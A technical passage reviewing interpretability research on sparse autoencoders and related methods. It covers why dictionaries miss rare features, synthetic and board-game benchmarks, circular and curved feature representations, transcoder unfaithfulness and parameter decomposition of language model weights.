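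reduction in FVU = (share of tokens with the feature) × (squared size of the feature / variance of the activations)

Suppose a feature occurs on one token in a billion and its squared size is a tenth of the variance. A latent for it lowers the FVU by only 0.00000001%. That latent could instead refine a common feature. For example, a dictionary that already has a latent for "dog" might gain one for a particular breed. If this removes an error equal to 1% of the variance on one token in 100,000, the FVU falls by 0.00001%, a thousand times as much as for the rare feature.

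The amount of training text also limits what a dictionary can learn, because even a dictionary of unlimited width cannot learn a feature that never activates in that text. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries on 500 million tokens. A feature that activates on average once per billion tokens has about a 61% chance of never occurring in a sample of that size.

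Rare features can matter as a group. Suppose a network has 1.2 billion features of equal size, and a dictionary has learned the 12 million most common. If a feature's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank, so that the hundredth most common occurs a hundredth as often as the first, the missing 99% of features make up about 21% of all feature occurrences. If frequency falls with the rank to the power 1.5, they make up only 0.02%. A dictionary that lacks almost all of a network's features could therefore miss a substantial part of the variance or almost none of it, depending on how quickly frequency falls with rank.

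### Estimates from what a model knows

In July 2024, Chris Olah of Anthropic used Claude's knowledge to estimate how many features the company's dictionaries were missing. A dictionary with 13 million latents included some for San Francisco neighborhoods. But Claude could answer questions about small coffee shops and street intersections, and Olah presumed that each neighborhood had at least a hundred businesses, streets and parks like these. This suggested that Claude had at least a hundred times as many features as the dictionary, or more than a billion. Claude also knew who Olah was, but the researchers were far from finding a "Chris Olah" feature. Olah suggested that there might be many more features for memorized passages, and that finding the rarest features might be impossible without far more efficient methods.

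The argument assumes that a network has a separate feature for each thing it knows about. But a network may represent some things by combining more general features, so the number of things it knows does not directly give the number of its features. With 30 features for neighborhoods and 50 for kinds of place, a network could represent 1,500 combinations, such as "coffee shop in the Mission". It would need something more specific to distinguish two coffee shops on the same street.

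Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic made a more direct check in 2024. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but their largest dictionary, with 34 million latents, had latents for only about 60% of them, as O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, recount. Templeton and colleagues also related a concept's frequency to the width needed to find it. A concept became more likely than not to have its own latent when its frequency in the training text was roughly

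1 / (number of latents that ever fire)

Only about 12 million of the dictionary's 34 million latents ever fired, so the threshold for learning a concept was around one occurrence per 12 million tokens. By the same rule, learning a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would take about a billion working latents. This rule makes sense if training picks out the most common features and a feature's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank. However, the rule is based on three dictionaries for one model, and other training methods might need fewer latents.

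### Recovering known features from artificial data

Nobody has a complete list of a real language model's features to check a dictionary against. Korznikov and colleagues therefore made artificial activations from 3,200 features, each a random direction in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They trained dictionaries with 3,200 latents and the correct number active at a time, then counted a feature as found if some latent's direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

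When every feature was equally common, a type of dictionary called BatchTopK explained 67% of the variance but found only 3 of the 3,200 features. Two other types did about as badly. Rarity cannot explain these failures, because every feature was active on one input in 160. The fourth type, TopK, found 99.9% of the features. TopK allows a fixed number of active latents on each input, while BatchTopK sets a total for a whole batch and lets the number vary between inputs. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that the stricter limit leaves TopK less room for alternative solutions.

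They then varied the frequency of the features from about one input in 16 to one in 316,000. All four types of dictionary explained about 71% of the variance. TopK found 43% of the features and the others found 7 to 9%. Almost all the features they found were among the most common. With this spread of frequencies, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all occurrences, and the most common 43% account for almost 99%. A dictionary can therefore miss more than half of the features, although those it misses are rarely active.

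These artificial activations are unusually crowded. If we estimate a feature's strength by taking the dot product of the activation with the feature's direction, the other 19 or so active features add a random error of about √(19/100), or 44% of a typical feature's strength. Real networks may have less interference, but crowding alone does not make recovery impossible, since TopK succeeded in the first test.

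Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built a less crowded test with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Some features tend to occur together, and others occur only when a more general feature does, as "dog" does with "animal". They trained dictionaries with 4,096 latents, because dictionaries for language models probably also have fewer latents than the model has features. To measure how well a latent detects its closest feature, they used the F1 score:

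F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + misses + false alarms)

A latent that fires on 80 of the 100 inputs containing a feature, and on 20 others, has an F1 score of 160/(160 + 20 + 20), or 0.8. The best type of dictionary averaged an F1 of about 0.88. Probes, simple classifiers trained with labels, averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. Allowing more latents to be active reduced misses but increased false alarms, so no setting removed both.

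Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that the type of dictionary that explained the most variance was poor at finding features. It selects latents one at a time, subtracting the contribution of each before choosing the next. Packing the features into fewer dimensions made this dictionary explain more of the variance but match the features less well, because it had learned to use accidental overlaps between them.

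Every feature in this benchmark is a single direction, so the failures cannot come from curved features or other structure that dictionaries are not designed to represent. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the failures come from the dictionaries and their training. But the benchmark does not test very rare features. Even at the lowest frequency they set, one input in 2,000, a feature would occur about 100,000 times in the 200 million training samples.

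### Known properties in chess and Othello models

Board games can be used to test dictionary learning on a trained network, because the rules determine many of the properties the network needs to track. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) used small transformers trained only on lists of moves. To predict legal moves, the networks have to infer where the pieces are from those lists.

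For chess, the researchers listed 768 properties, one for each of the 12 kinds of piece on each of the 64 squares, such as "a white knight on f3". Their coverage score is the average, over all the properties, of the best F1 that any single latent achieves. The board reconstruction score lets several latents contribute. It uses a latent for a property if the piece was on that square at least 95% of the times the latent fired in other games. If any of these latents fires, that counts as a prediction that the piece is there.

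| | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best dictionaries | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Dictionaries for a network with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |

The probes show that a linear classifier can read nearly all of this information from the network's activations. The low scores for random networks show that the dictionaries were detecting something the trained networks had learned. Coverage is an average of F1 scores, so a coverage of 0.48 does not mean that the dictionaries found 48% of the properties. Much of the loss seems to come from splitting. Suppose five latents each fire on a different fifth of the positions with a white knight on f3, and never without one. The best single latent has an F1 of only 0.33, although together the five detect the knight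 perfectly. Splitting would explain why reconstruction scores are so much higher than coverage.

A dictionary can also lack a latent for a concept because the network does not represent that concept. Shi and colleagues also tested 15 strategic concepts, such as whether a piece is pinned. The probes had an F1 below 0.95 on six of them, and the dictionaries did worst on the same six. Without the probes, it would be hard to tell a concept that the dictionary missed from one that the network represents poorly.

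A high reconstruction score can also overstate what a dictionary has learned. At the first layer, where probes find little information about the board, dictionaries still scored 0.52. The score fell to 0.01 when the researchers excluded pieces on their starting squares, so most of it came from predicting that pieces had not moved.

### How a larger feature can hide a smaller one

Which features a dictionary learns depends on more than frequency. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) studied how GPT-2 completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that occurs only once. The researchers already knew which parts of the network do this task and that those parts need the two names and their order.

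At one attention head, the activations contained both the repeated name and the name to be predicted, and removing either had about the same effect on the output. Yet SAEs trained on these sentences learned latents for many of the names to be predicted and for few of the repeated names. The directions for the names to be predicted were slightly longer. When the researchers shrank them, the SAEs learned more latents for the repeated names. The formula for the reduction in FVU predicts this kind of result, because the reduction depends on a feature's frequency and squared size but not on how much the feature matters to the network.

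### Whether standard tests notice the missing features

Researchers usually compare dictionaries with indirect tests, such as how accurately a description of a latent predicts its activity. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) checked six of the tests in SAEBench. It scored 35 dictionaries for the artificial data from SynthSAEBench, along with deliberately damaged dictionaries and an "oracle" that had 4,096 of the true directions and their exact strengths.

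Shi and colleagues report that one of the tests, spurious correlation removal, ranked the oracle below 11 of the 35 trained dictionaries. Another, sparse probing, measures how well a few latents can classify texts by a named concept. The dictionaries all scored above 99% on its standard version, although their average cosine similarity with the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Scores also varied when a test was repeated on the same dictionary, typically by 0.2% for some tests and 23% for another. The audit advises against using two of the tests, including spurious correlation removal.

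Korznikov and colleagues tested how well a dictionary can score on real activations when it has learned very little. They trained SAEs on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B but held parts of them at or near their random starting values. The table shows results for BatchTopK dictionaries with about 160 active latents per token. In the editing test, researchers swap latents to make the model place Paris in Japan, for example, while still saying that people there speak French. Random guessing scores 50% on the classification tests, and an edit that changed nothing would score about 50% on the editing test.

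| Dictionary | Variance explained | Classifying with one latent | Classifying with five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85% | 72% | 85% | 72% |
| Directions kept near random start | 79% | 66% | 72% | 73% |
| Directions fixed at random | 57% | 69% | 80% | 55% |
| Encoder fixed at random | 48% | 64% | 73% | 64% |

Descriptions were also almost as accurate for the dictionary whose directions were kept near their random start (88%) as for the fully trained one (90%). The random directions come close on several scores, but no restricted dictionary matches the trained one on all of them. Repeating each experiment three times, across three layers and two models, gave 30 comparisons. The fully trained dictionary explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons, was significantly better at single-latent classification in 21, and was significantly better at editing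 in 20. At the other two layers, every dictionary scored close to 50% on editing, so that test was not very informative there.

The "near random" directions could still learn during training, as long as their cosine similarity with their starting points stayed at or above 0.8. A direction at that limit has a component of length 0.6 that training can set freely, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, so it could reach a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with a real feature. The encoder, which determines when each latent fires, could learn without restriction. But when Korznikov and colleagues raised the limit to 0.95, which shrinks the free component to 0.31, the editing score fell only from 73% to 68%, so the directions' freedom to move does not explain most of the result.

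Among more than 70,000 latents, some will match a named concept by chance, which may be why random directions do so well at classification. Heap and colleagues found something similar when they randomised the network instead of the dictionary. A low score on these tests can still reveal a bad dictionary, but a high score is weak evidence that the dictionary's latents match the network's features.

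Makelov and colleagues had already found a test that random directions do fail. They took two versions of a sentence that differed in one respect, such as a name, and changed only a few latents to turn the activation for one into the activation for the other. They checked whether the network's prediction changed as it would if they replaced the whole activation.

For comparison, they built a dictionary from labels by averaging the activations for each name and each word order. Swapping one of these labelled directions for another gave the expected prediction more than 80% of the time. SAEs trained on the same kind of sentence could control the word order and, to a small extent, the name to be predicted, but this took more changes. SAEs whose directions were fixed at random did much worse, even when trained on these sentences.

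In the same experiment, general-purpose SAEs trained on ordinary web text did only about as well as SAEs with random directions, and often needed changes to 32 or more latents to have a clear effect. The random SAEs had an advantage because the rest of their training used sentences from the task. Makelov and colleagues also did not tune their SAEs thoroughly, and both the SAEs and GPT-2 are now old. Still, the test distinguishes learned directions from random ones only when the SAE is trained specifically on the task.

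### Probes and the search for unknown concepts

Researchers often want to detect one particular concept, and can train a probe to do so instead of searching a dictionary. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni et al., 2025) compared the two approaches under four difficult conditions: few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data. Classifiers that used SAE latents did worse on average than ordinary logistic regression in all four, although they did better on some individual datasets. Adding SAE latents to a collection of standard methods brought no consistent improvement.

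In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team also published negative results. When it tested ways to detect harmful requests, probes on raw activations handled unfamiliar kinds of request better than probes on SAE latents. The team said it would give SAE research lower priority. In the 2026 results from SynthSAEBench, the gap between dictionaries and probes also appears in artificial data where every feature is a straight direction. This weakens the argument that dictionary learning may work well on the straight directions it was designed to find, and score poorly on language models because they may not store their features that way.

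Comparing dictionaries with probes assumes that somebody already knows what to look for. To train a probe, researchers need a named concept and labelled examples. They need neither to train a dictionary, so they can use one to find concepts that nobody had thought to test. Makelov and colleagues used SAE latents to find several details of the closely studied sentence-completion circuit that earlier work had not reported. Karvonen and colleagues inspected latents and found one that fired whenever a rook threatened a queen, wherever the two pieces stood.

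Researchers can also combine dictionaries with probes. A researcher could find an unexpected latent, collect examples of the concept it suggests, and then train a probe to detect that concept more reliably. A dictionary is therefore useful even if it misses most features, as long as enough of its suggestions are right. However, a probe can detect a property in the activations that the network never uses. To show that the network relies on what a probe or latent has found, researchers need to change the activation and measure the effect.

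### Dictionaries for a single subject

If a dictionary favors common concepts over rare ones, one remedy is to train it on text where the rare ones appear more often. Suppose the name of a disease occurs once in 10 million tokens of general text, and only in the medical writing that makes up one-thousandth of that text. The name then occurs once in every 10,000 medical tokens. A training set of 49 million tokens would contain it about 4,900 times if the text were all medical, compared with about five times if the text were general.

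O'Neill and colleagues trained SAEs on 49 million tokens of medical questions and answers, using layer 20 of two Gemma 2 models. These SAEs explained about 15 to 20% more of the variance than Gemma Scope SAEs of the same width and sparsity, and left less linear error, the part that Engels and colleagues had linked to missing features. Some latents matched specific medical concepts, such as infectious mononucleosis.

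The training text consisted mostly of multiple-choice exam questions in a uniform format, so part of the improvement may come from the dictionary learning that format rather than medical content. Training another dictionary on exam questions about a different subject would help separate the two effects.

O'Neill and colleagues argue that dictionaries of a reasonable size could learn all the features needed for a given field. Such dictionaries would be useful for questions about that field, but researchers would have to choose it in advance. A dictionary for medicine could easily miss a concept from another field that the network uses to answer medical questions. Covering all of a language model's knowledge would take many dictionaries, and the same feature might appear in several of them as different latents.

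### What a missing latent can show

Finding a latent for a concept and failing to find one provide different amounts of evidence about whether a network represents that concept. Suppose the prior probability that the network represents the concept is 50%, and the search has a 1% chance of finding a convincing latent if it doesn't. The table shows how the search result changes the probability that the network represents the concept.

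| Chance that the dictionary has a latent for the concept, if the network represents it | Probability after finding a latent | Probability after finding none |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 98% | 29% |
| 5% | 83% | 49% |

The first row uses the share of London boroughs that Templeton and colleagues found, and the second stands for a much rarer concept. In the second row, an unsuccessful search barely changes the probability. A successful one is strong evidence, but only because false matches are rare in this example. If the false-match rate were 5% instead of 1%, finding a latent for the rarer concept would be no evidence. The experiments with random directions show that good scores on standard tests do not guarantee a low false-match rate. Researchers can reduce the rate by testing the latent on new text and checking that changing the latent has the expected effect.

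Even if a dictionary has a latent for a concept, that latent may stay off when the concept is present. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how often latents that were active on a text stayed active on a paraphrase of it. They trained TopK dictionaries on GPT-2 and tested "rare" latents, which they defined as firing on 0.5 to 5% of inputs. These latents stayed active 65% of the time in the narrowest dictionary and 58.5% of the time in one four times as wide, which also allowed more active latents per token. The most common latents stayed active at least 95% of the time in both dictionaries.

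Most of the decline came from increasing the number of active latents. Going from 32 to 128 per token lowered the average for rare latents from 64.5% to 49.7%, while changing the width made little difference. Reconstruction improved over the same range, so the FVU would not reveal this problem either. Rare latents tend to be barely strong enough to be among the active ones, and a small change in wording can turn them off. Some of them may detect particular words, and those should turn off when the words change. But Huang and colleagues raised the figure by almost nine percentage points with an extra training objective that barely affected reconstruction, which suggests that some of the losses are avoidable.

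These problems compound when someone uses a dictionary to check that a concept is absent. If 60% of the relevant concepts have a latent, and each latent fires on 60% of the texts where its concept is present, the dictionary detects a concept only 36% of the time. A safety audit could therefore find no active latent for deception even though the network represents deception.

Researchers can strengthen a claim that a concept is absent by measuring how often their search finds similar concepts that the network is known to represent, such as ones of about the same frequency. They can also train a probe for the concept. If the probe succeeds, the information is in the activations and the dictionary has missed it or split it across several features. If a probe trained on plenty of good examples also fails, the network may not represent the concept at that layer, or may represent it in a form that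 a linear probe cannot detect.

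## Structure and computation that single sparse directions do not describe

Dictionary learning assumes that a feature is a single direction, that it is inactive on most tokens, and that it belongs to the layer under study. Networks also represent things in ways that break these assumptions. Even a complete list of features would not explain how the weights compute some features from others.

### Days of the week on a circle

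GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week as points around a circle in calendar order, and do the same for the months. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) found these circles by grouping SAE latents that point in similar directions and plotting what each group reconstructs. Its experiments altering activations in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B showed that these models use the circles to add days or months, for example to work out which day comes two days after Monday.

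Any pair of ordinary features spans a plane, so the researchers count a feature as two-dimensional only if no rotation or shift of the axes can split it into two independent features, or into features that never occur together. Latitude and longitude are roughly independent, so they count as two features. A dog has only one breed, so each breed counts as a separate feature. A circle can't be split either way, because a point's horizontal position limits its vertical position to at most two values, and no straight line passes through more than two of its points.

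A dictionary can still reconstruct a circle by covering it with latents. Suppose a network stores the time of day on a circle of radius 1, a dictionary has n latents pointing at evenly spaced times, and only the nearest latent is active. If the true time is at an angle δ from that latent's direction, the best reconstruction leaves a squared error of sin² δ. Averaged over the circle, this gives

FVU = 1/2 − (n/4π) · sin(2π/n)

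| | 8 latents | 64 latents |
|---|---|---|
| FVU | 5.0% | 0.08% |
| Part of the day that each latent covers | 3 hours | 22.5 minutes |
| Connections needed for the rule "three hours later" | 8 | 64 |

With more latents, the error almost disappears but the description gets longer. All 64 labels could be accurate ("just after nine in the morning") without describing the circle or the fact that 23:50 is close to 00:10. On the circle, "three hours later" is a rotation by 45 degrees, which takes one number to describe.

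The dictionary could instead use four latents, pointing right, up, left and down, and reconstruct every point exactly with two active at a time. But their activities would add up to 4/π (about 1.27) on average, while a single latent pointing almost exactly at the right time needs an activity of only about 1. The usual L1 penalty is therefore lower for the longer description.

### Whether the gaps between the days mean anything

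In the example, every point on the circle counts as a meaningful time. In Anthropic's July 2024 updates, Chris Olah suggested testing for this kind of continuity by checking whether "midnight on Tuesday" lies between Tuesday and Wednesday. Engels and colleagues had seen a similar effect, with early times shifting a day's representation towards the previous day and late times shifting it towards the next.

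In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) examined these shifts more closely in Llama 3.1 8B. Stating a clock time moved a day's activation by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far. Pushing the activation along the circle barely changed the hour the model predicted for a train's departure. An equal push off the circle, in the direction that separates early from late times, changed the predicted hour by one to two hours.

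They also moved the activation around the circle at layer 2, and the model's predictions stayed almost constant near each day and changed quickly in between. Activations from ordinary web text also clustered around the seven days. Seven separate latents may therefore be a fair description of the days of the week, although they would leave out the order of the days. Whether this holds seems to depend on the layer, because the same movement at layer 28, close to the output, changed the predictions more smoothly.

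### A curve for counting characters

The number of characters in a line is a better candidate for a continuous feature. Claude 3.5 Haiku needs this count to decide where to break lines in fixed-width text. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) averaged the model's activations for each count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages follow a twisting curve. Six dimensions contain 95% of the variance among these averages. Replacing the part of an activation in these six dimensions with the average for a different count changed where the model broke the line.

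The curve is a compromise between a single straight direction, along which neighbouring counts would be hard to tell apart, and a separate dimension for each count, which would use too many dimensions. A linear probe can still predict the count accurately (R² = 0.985), so a successful linear probe does not show that the network stores a quantity along a straight line.

Ten latents from a dictionary of 10 million cover the curve, each active over a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65. Usually two or three are active at once, and together they closely reproduce the 150 averages. Their activity plotted against the count looks like a set of tuning curves. Automated descriptions may miss what such latents do, because the passages that activate them don't have to share any words or subject. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* documents such failures in open models.

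The next step of the computation is easier to describe with curves than with latents. The network compares the count with the line width, which it represents on a second curve. Some attention heads rotate one curve to line up with the other at a fixed offset, which makes the dot product large when the line is nearly full. Described with latents, the same step is a long list of connections between count latents and width latents. Gurnee and colleagues call this extra length a "complexity tax".

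But they needed the dictionary to find the mechanism. Their first attempt, which used probes without an attribution graph, made little progress because they had trained the probes to detect quantities that the model does not represent cleanly.

### How curves can use up a dictionary

Covering a curve also takes latents away from other features. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, model training as a choice of how many latents to spend on each feature. They assume that the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to i^−(1+α), and that spending n latents on a feature leaves a loss proportional to n^−β. The number of features that a dictionary with N latents discovers then grows as

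N, if β is greater than α

N^((1+β)/(1+α)), if β is less than α

An extra latent on a common curve reduces the loss by an amount proportional to n^−(1+β), and a first latent for a new feature reduces it by an amount proportional to i^−(1+α). If β is small, refining the curve stays worthwhile even after it has a great many latents. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, a dictionary with ten times as many latents would discover only 5.4 times as many features. In one simulation where only the most common feature was curved, a dictionary with 100 million latents discovered just 3 million features.

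A circle probably wouldn't cause this problem. In the time-of-day example, the error falls roughly as 1/n², so β is 2 if we count only reconstruction error. More generally, n latents on a surface with q dimensions are about n^(−1/q) apart, so β is about 2/q. With α = 0.5, the problem would start only above four dimensions. Michaud and colleagues also found that SAEs did not use many latents to cover artificial shapes whose points varied in both direction and distance from the centre, as points would if a feature can be weak or strong. They leave open whether real dictionaries have the problem, because nobody knows the true frequencies or shapes.

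Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied how SAEs represent curves in a real model in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* Ideally, a small, fixed group of latents would span the few dimensions that contain the curve, and all of them would be active on every input from it. At the other extreme, each latent would cover a different stretch of the curve. They trained five types of SAE on Llama 3.1 8B and kept those that explained more than 85% of the variance. They then reconstructed each curve from a growing set of latents, adding the most useful first. The reconstructions kept improving well past the number of latents needed to span the curve's dimensions.

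The SAEs had therefore done something in between, which the paper calls dilution. Many overlapping latents jointly represent the curve, and no small group accounts for it. When the inputs were years, some latents responded to the last digit and so were active for one year in every ten, while others carried information about the decade.

Someone who knew which latents belonged together could recover the curve from them. Similar direction is an unreliable guide, because latents for distant parts of a curve may point in quite different directions. Bhalla and colleagues instead fitted a model of which latents are active together:

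probability of a pattern ∝ exp(sum of Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ over pairs + sum of hᵢsᵢ)

Here sᵢ is 1 if latent i is active and −1 otherwise, and hᵢ accounts for how often it is active. After accounting for all the other latents, the coupling Jᵢⱼ is positive if two latents tend to be active together and negative if one tends to be inactive when the other is active. A strong coupling of either sign suggests that two latents describe the same thing. This method recovered groups for temperature, color and political bias. It also found a group nobody had looked for, which represents the degree of measurement uncertainty in scientific text. But latents that belong to several curves make the groups less distinct, and Bhalla and colleagues describe the method as a workaround.

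### Signals that are almost always on

A sparsity penalty also distorts signals that are present on most tokens. Suppose one latent is responsible for a signal of strength s. With an L1 penalty, its best activity z minimises

(s − z)² + λz

which gives z = s − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 0.4, a signal of strength 1 shrinks to 0.8 and a signal of 0.2 disappears. For a rare feature, this costs a little accuracy on a few tokens. For a constant signal, it happens on every token. In an SAE with a fixed number of active latents, a constant signal instead takes up one of the places on every token. A signal that can be positive or negative needs two latents, because a latent's activity can't go below zero.

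SAEs learn such "dense" latents anyway, and experiments in 2025 suggested that these latents reflect signals in the network rather than just a by-product of SAE training. Dense latents tend to come in pairs that point in opposite directions, as expected if each pair represents a signal that can be positive or negative. When researchers removed the directions of the dense latents from the activations and trained new SAEs on the result, far fewer dense latents appeared. Some dense latents track position in the text, and others mark parts of speech, influence how certain the model's prediction is, or favor words with a particular letter.

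Dense latents are also hard to describe from examples. If nearly every passage activates a latent, the information lies in how strongly it activates, which a yes-or-no detection test does not measure.

### Features that build up over several layers

In the counting study, many attention heads each contributed a piece of the curve, because the output of one head does not vary enough to form the whole shape. A dictionary trained on one head's output could therefore describe at most part of the representation that later layers use.

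Suppose layers 3 and 4 each add 1 unit along the same direction. An SAE trained only on what layer 4 writes finds a feature of strength 1, although later layers read a strength of 2. An SAE trained on the residual stream after layer 4 finds the full 2 but doesn't show that two layers contributed. If researchers train SAEs at several points in the residual stream, each SAE has its own latent for the feature, and the researchers have to work out that these latents represent the same feature.

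One remedy is a crosscoder, a dictionary whose latents can each cover several layers. Gurnee and colleagues used a version of the crosscoder in their counting study. Cross-layer transcoders have the same advantage.

### Storing features and computing with them

Even a dictionary that overcame all these problems and listed every feature in every layer would lack the rules that connect the features, and those rules may take up more of the network than the features do. Under the bounds from the first section, which Adler and Shavit prove in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024), and ignoring constant factors, increasing the number of features from a million to a billion raises the width needed to store them by 50%. It raises the minimum width needed to compute any chosen list of an equal number of pairwise "and"s about 39-fold.

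A network can still compute more "and"s than it has neurons, by sharing the neurons. For example, a network might have 3,000 neurons and 1,000 input features, two of which are on at a time. Each neuron is connected to a random tenth of the inputs and fires only if two of them are on. About 30 neurons receive both "French" and "question", and all 30 fire when both features are on. When "French" is on with some other feature, only about three of the 30 fire, and a threshold in the next layer can remove this small false signal. The same 3,000 neurons can be used to compute the "and" of each of the 499,500 pairs of inputs.

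In this network, each neuron takes part in nearly 5,000 "and"s. It is hard to tell from a neuron's activity which of them the network relies on, because that depends on which combinations of neurons later layers use. It is unclear whether trained networks work this way. Adler and Shavit's construction is sparse, whereas *Compressed Computation* (2025) describes dense circuits in a toy model of the same problem.

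### The same output by a different mechanism

Transcoders are supposed to describe computation, but a transcoder can copy a layer's outputs without copying its method. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, shows this with a network that takes the absolute value of each entry of its input:

yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

A transcoder trained on random sparse inputs learned almost exactly these pieces. Olah then made a single input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), appear in 5% of the training data. The transcoder developed a latent that recognises p and outputs all of it at once:

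contribution to y = p · ReLU(λ(p · x) − b)

This lets the transcoder handle p with one active latent instead of three, which lowers the sparsity penalty. The transcoder's output for p is correct, but the network doesn't treat p specially, and the two differ on nearby inputs. If λ = 1, b = 2 and no other latent is active, the transcoder maps (0.9, 1, 1, 0, …) to (0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0, …), while the network returns it unchanged.

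The Jacobian, which records how much each output responds to a small change in each input, exposes the problem. In the network, each output responds only to its own input. In the transcoder, each of the first three outputs responds to all three inputs at p. Olah therefore added a penalty on the difference between the two Jacobians, which training can estimate cheaply with random vectors v:

average of ‖J(MLP)v − J(transcoder)v‖²

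The penalty removed the latent for p but left some other latents slightly inaccurate. Olah presents the result as preliminary. A transcoder might satisfy the penalty without copying the mechanism. In a network with superposition, the true Jacobian also contains small side effects of shared neurons, which a good transcoder perhaps should not copy.

Cross-layer transcoders can also skip steps that the network takes, as the Copenhagen graphs suggested. Suppose layer 1 computes u from the input and layer 2 computes v from u. A single cross-layer latent in layer 1 can write both u and v with zero error. According to the resulting graph, erasing u between the layers would not affect v, but in the network it would make v disappear. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this kind of shortcut in a toy model whose circuit is known. Erasing intermediate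 values in the real network is therefore a useful check on a graph that shows only short paths.

### Splitting the weights instead of the activations

Parameter decomposition tries to avoid these problems by splitting the network's own weights into parts. In the version by Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, each weight matrix becomes a sum:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + … + Δ

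Each term, called a subcomponent, takes the dot product of the activation with v and scales u by the result. If the dot product is zero, the subcomponent contributes nothing on that token. The matrix Δ is the remainder, which training keeps small.

A separate network gives each subcomponent an importance g, from 0 to 1, on each token. Unimportant subcomponents should be removable without changing the model's output. To enforce this, training multiplies each subcomponent by a number between g and 1. If g is 1, the subcomponent stays as it is. If g is 0, training may remove it, keep it or shrink it. The loss adds up five terms, each with its own weight:

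- the change in the model's output when these numbers are random
- the change in the output when an optimiser picks the most damaging numbers it can find
- the total importance of all subcomponents
- an extra penalty for subcomponents that are important on many tokens
- the size of Δ

The first two terms require the output to stay the same when any combination of unimportant subcomponents is removed. If it only had to stay the same when all of them were removed together, a decomposition could meet the requirement with a separate set of weights for each training text, marking only that set as important. This would be a lookup table, unrelated to how the network works. The stricter requirement rules it out because switching some of the other sets back on would change the output. The stricter requirement also ensures that subcomponents that cancel each other count as important. If one adds 5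 to an output and another subtracts 5, removing both changes nothing, but removing only one changes the output.

Earlier versions of the method recovered known mechanisms in toy models. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) found the expected two-step circuit in a toy transformer that continues repeated patterns, and subcomponents for concepts such as "golf" and "basketball" in GPT-2 small. Bushnaq and colleagues then decomposed all the attention and MLP weight matrices of a four-layer language model. These matrices hold about 28 million of the model's 67 million parameters. Most of the rest are in the token embeddings, which the researchers did not decompose. Of about 10,000 subcomponents in use, 205 were important on an average token.

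| Version of the model | Loss | Share of training compute for the same loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, without Δ | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant subcomponents scaled down at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above zero | 2.94 | 12% |

The last row is the sparse explanation that a person would read, and using it degrades the model as much as losing most of its training compute would. A single SAE degraded GPT-4 about as much by this measure, although the two models are too different to compare closely.

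The clearest advantage over dictionaries is that the subcomponents do not split. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of subcomponents available by a factor of eight, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. In transcoders for the same model, the number of latents in use grew almost in proportion to the number available. The decomposition also raised the loss less than transcoders did at the same sparsity. But it was trained on the model's output and the transcoders on activations, and this second advantage disappeared when the researchers matched the training objectives.

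The method also applies to attention patterns, which attribution graphs normally treat as fixed. It writes the score that determines how much one token attends to another as a sum over pairs of subcomponents, one from the query matrix and one from the key matrix. In layer 1, one such pair makes several heads attend to the most recent tokens. The two subcomponents are important on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens, so this mechanism is dense but has a clear function. Removing the query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens.

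### Where parameter decomposition falls short

The subcomponents labelled unimportant are less removable than intended. In a search for their most damaging combination, the KL divergence from the original output was 0.83 after 20 steps, 3.8 after 80 and 40 after 320, so some combinations change the output completely. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that requiring perfect robustness would be too strict, because an optimiser can exploit tiny side effects that never matter in practice, but they don't know how much robustness is enough.

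Splitting the weights into subcomponents does not fully explain the computation either. Each subcomponent is a linear map, and much of what a network computes happens where several subcomponents feed into the same nonlinear neuron. Bushnaq and colleagues trace influence between subcomponents with attribution graphs, but these graphs alone are not enough to calculate the model's output.

Bushnaq and colleagues used their understanding of a subcomponent involved in emoticons to edit it directly, so that the model would continue emoticons with the letter "o". The edit worked, but conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples produced fewer side effects, and the researchers had picked a task that suited the method.

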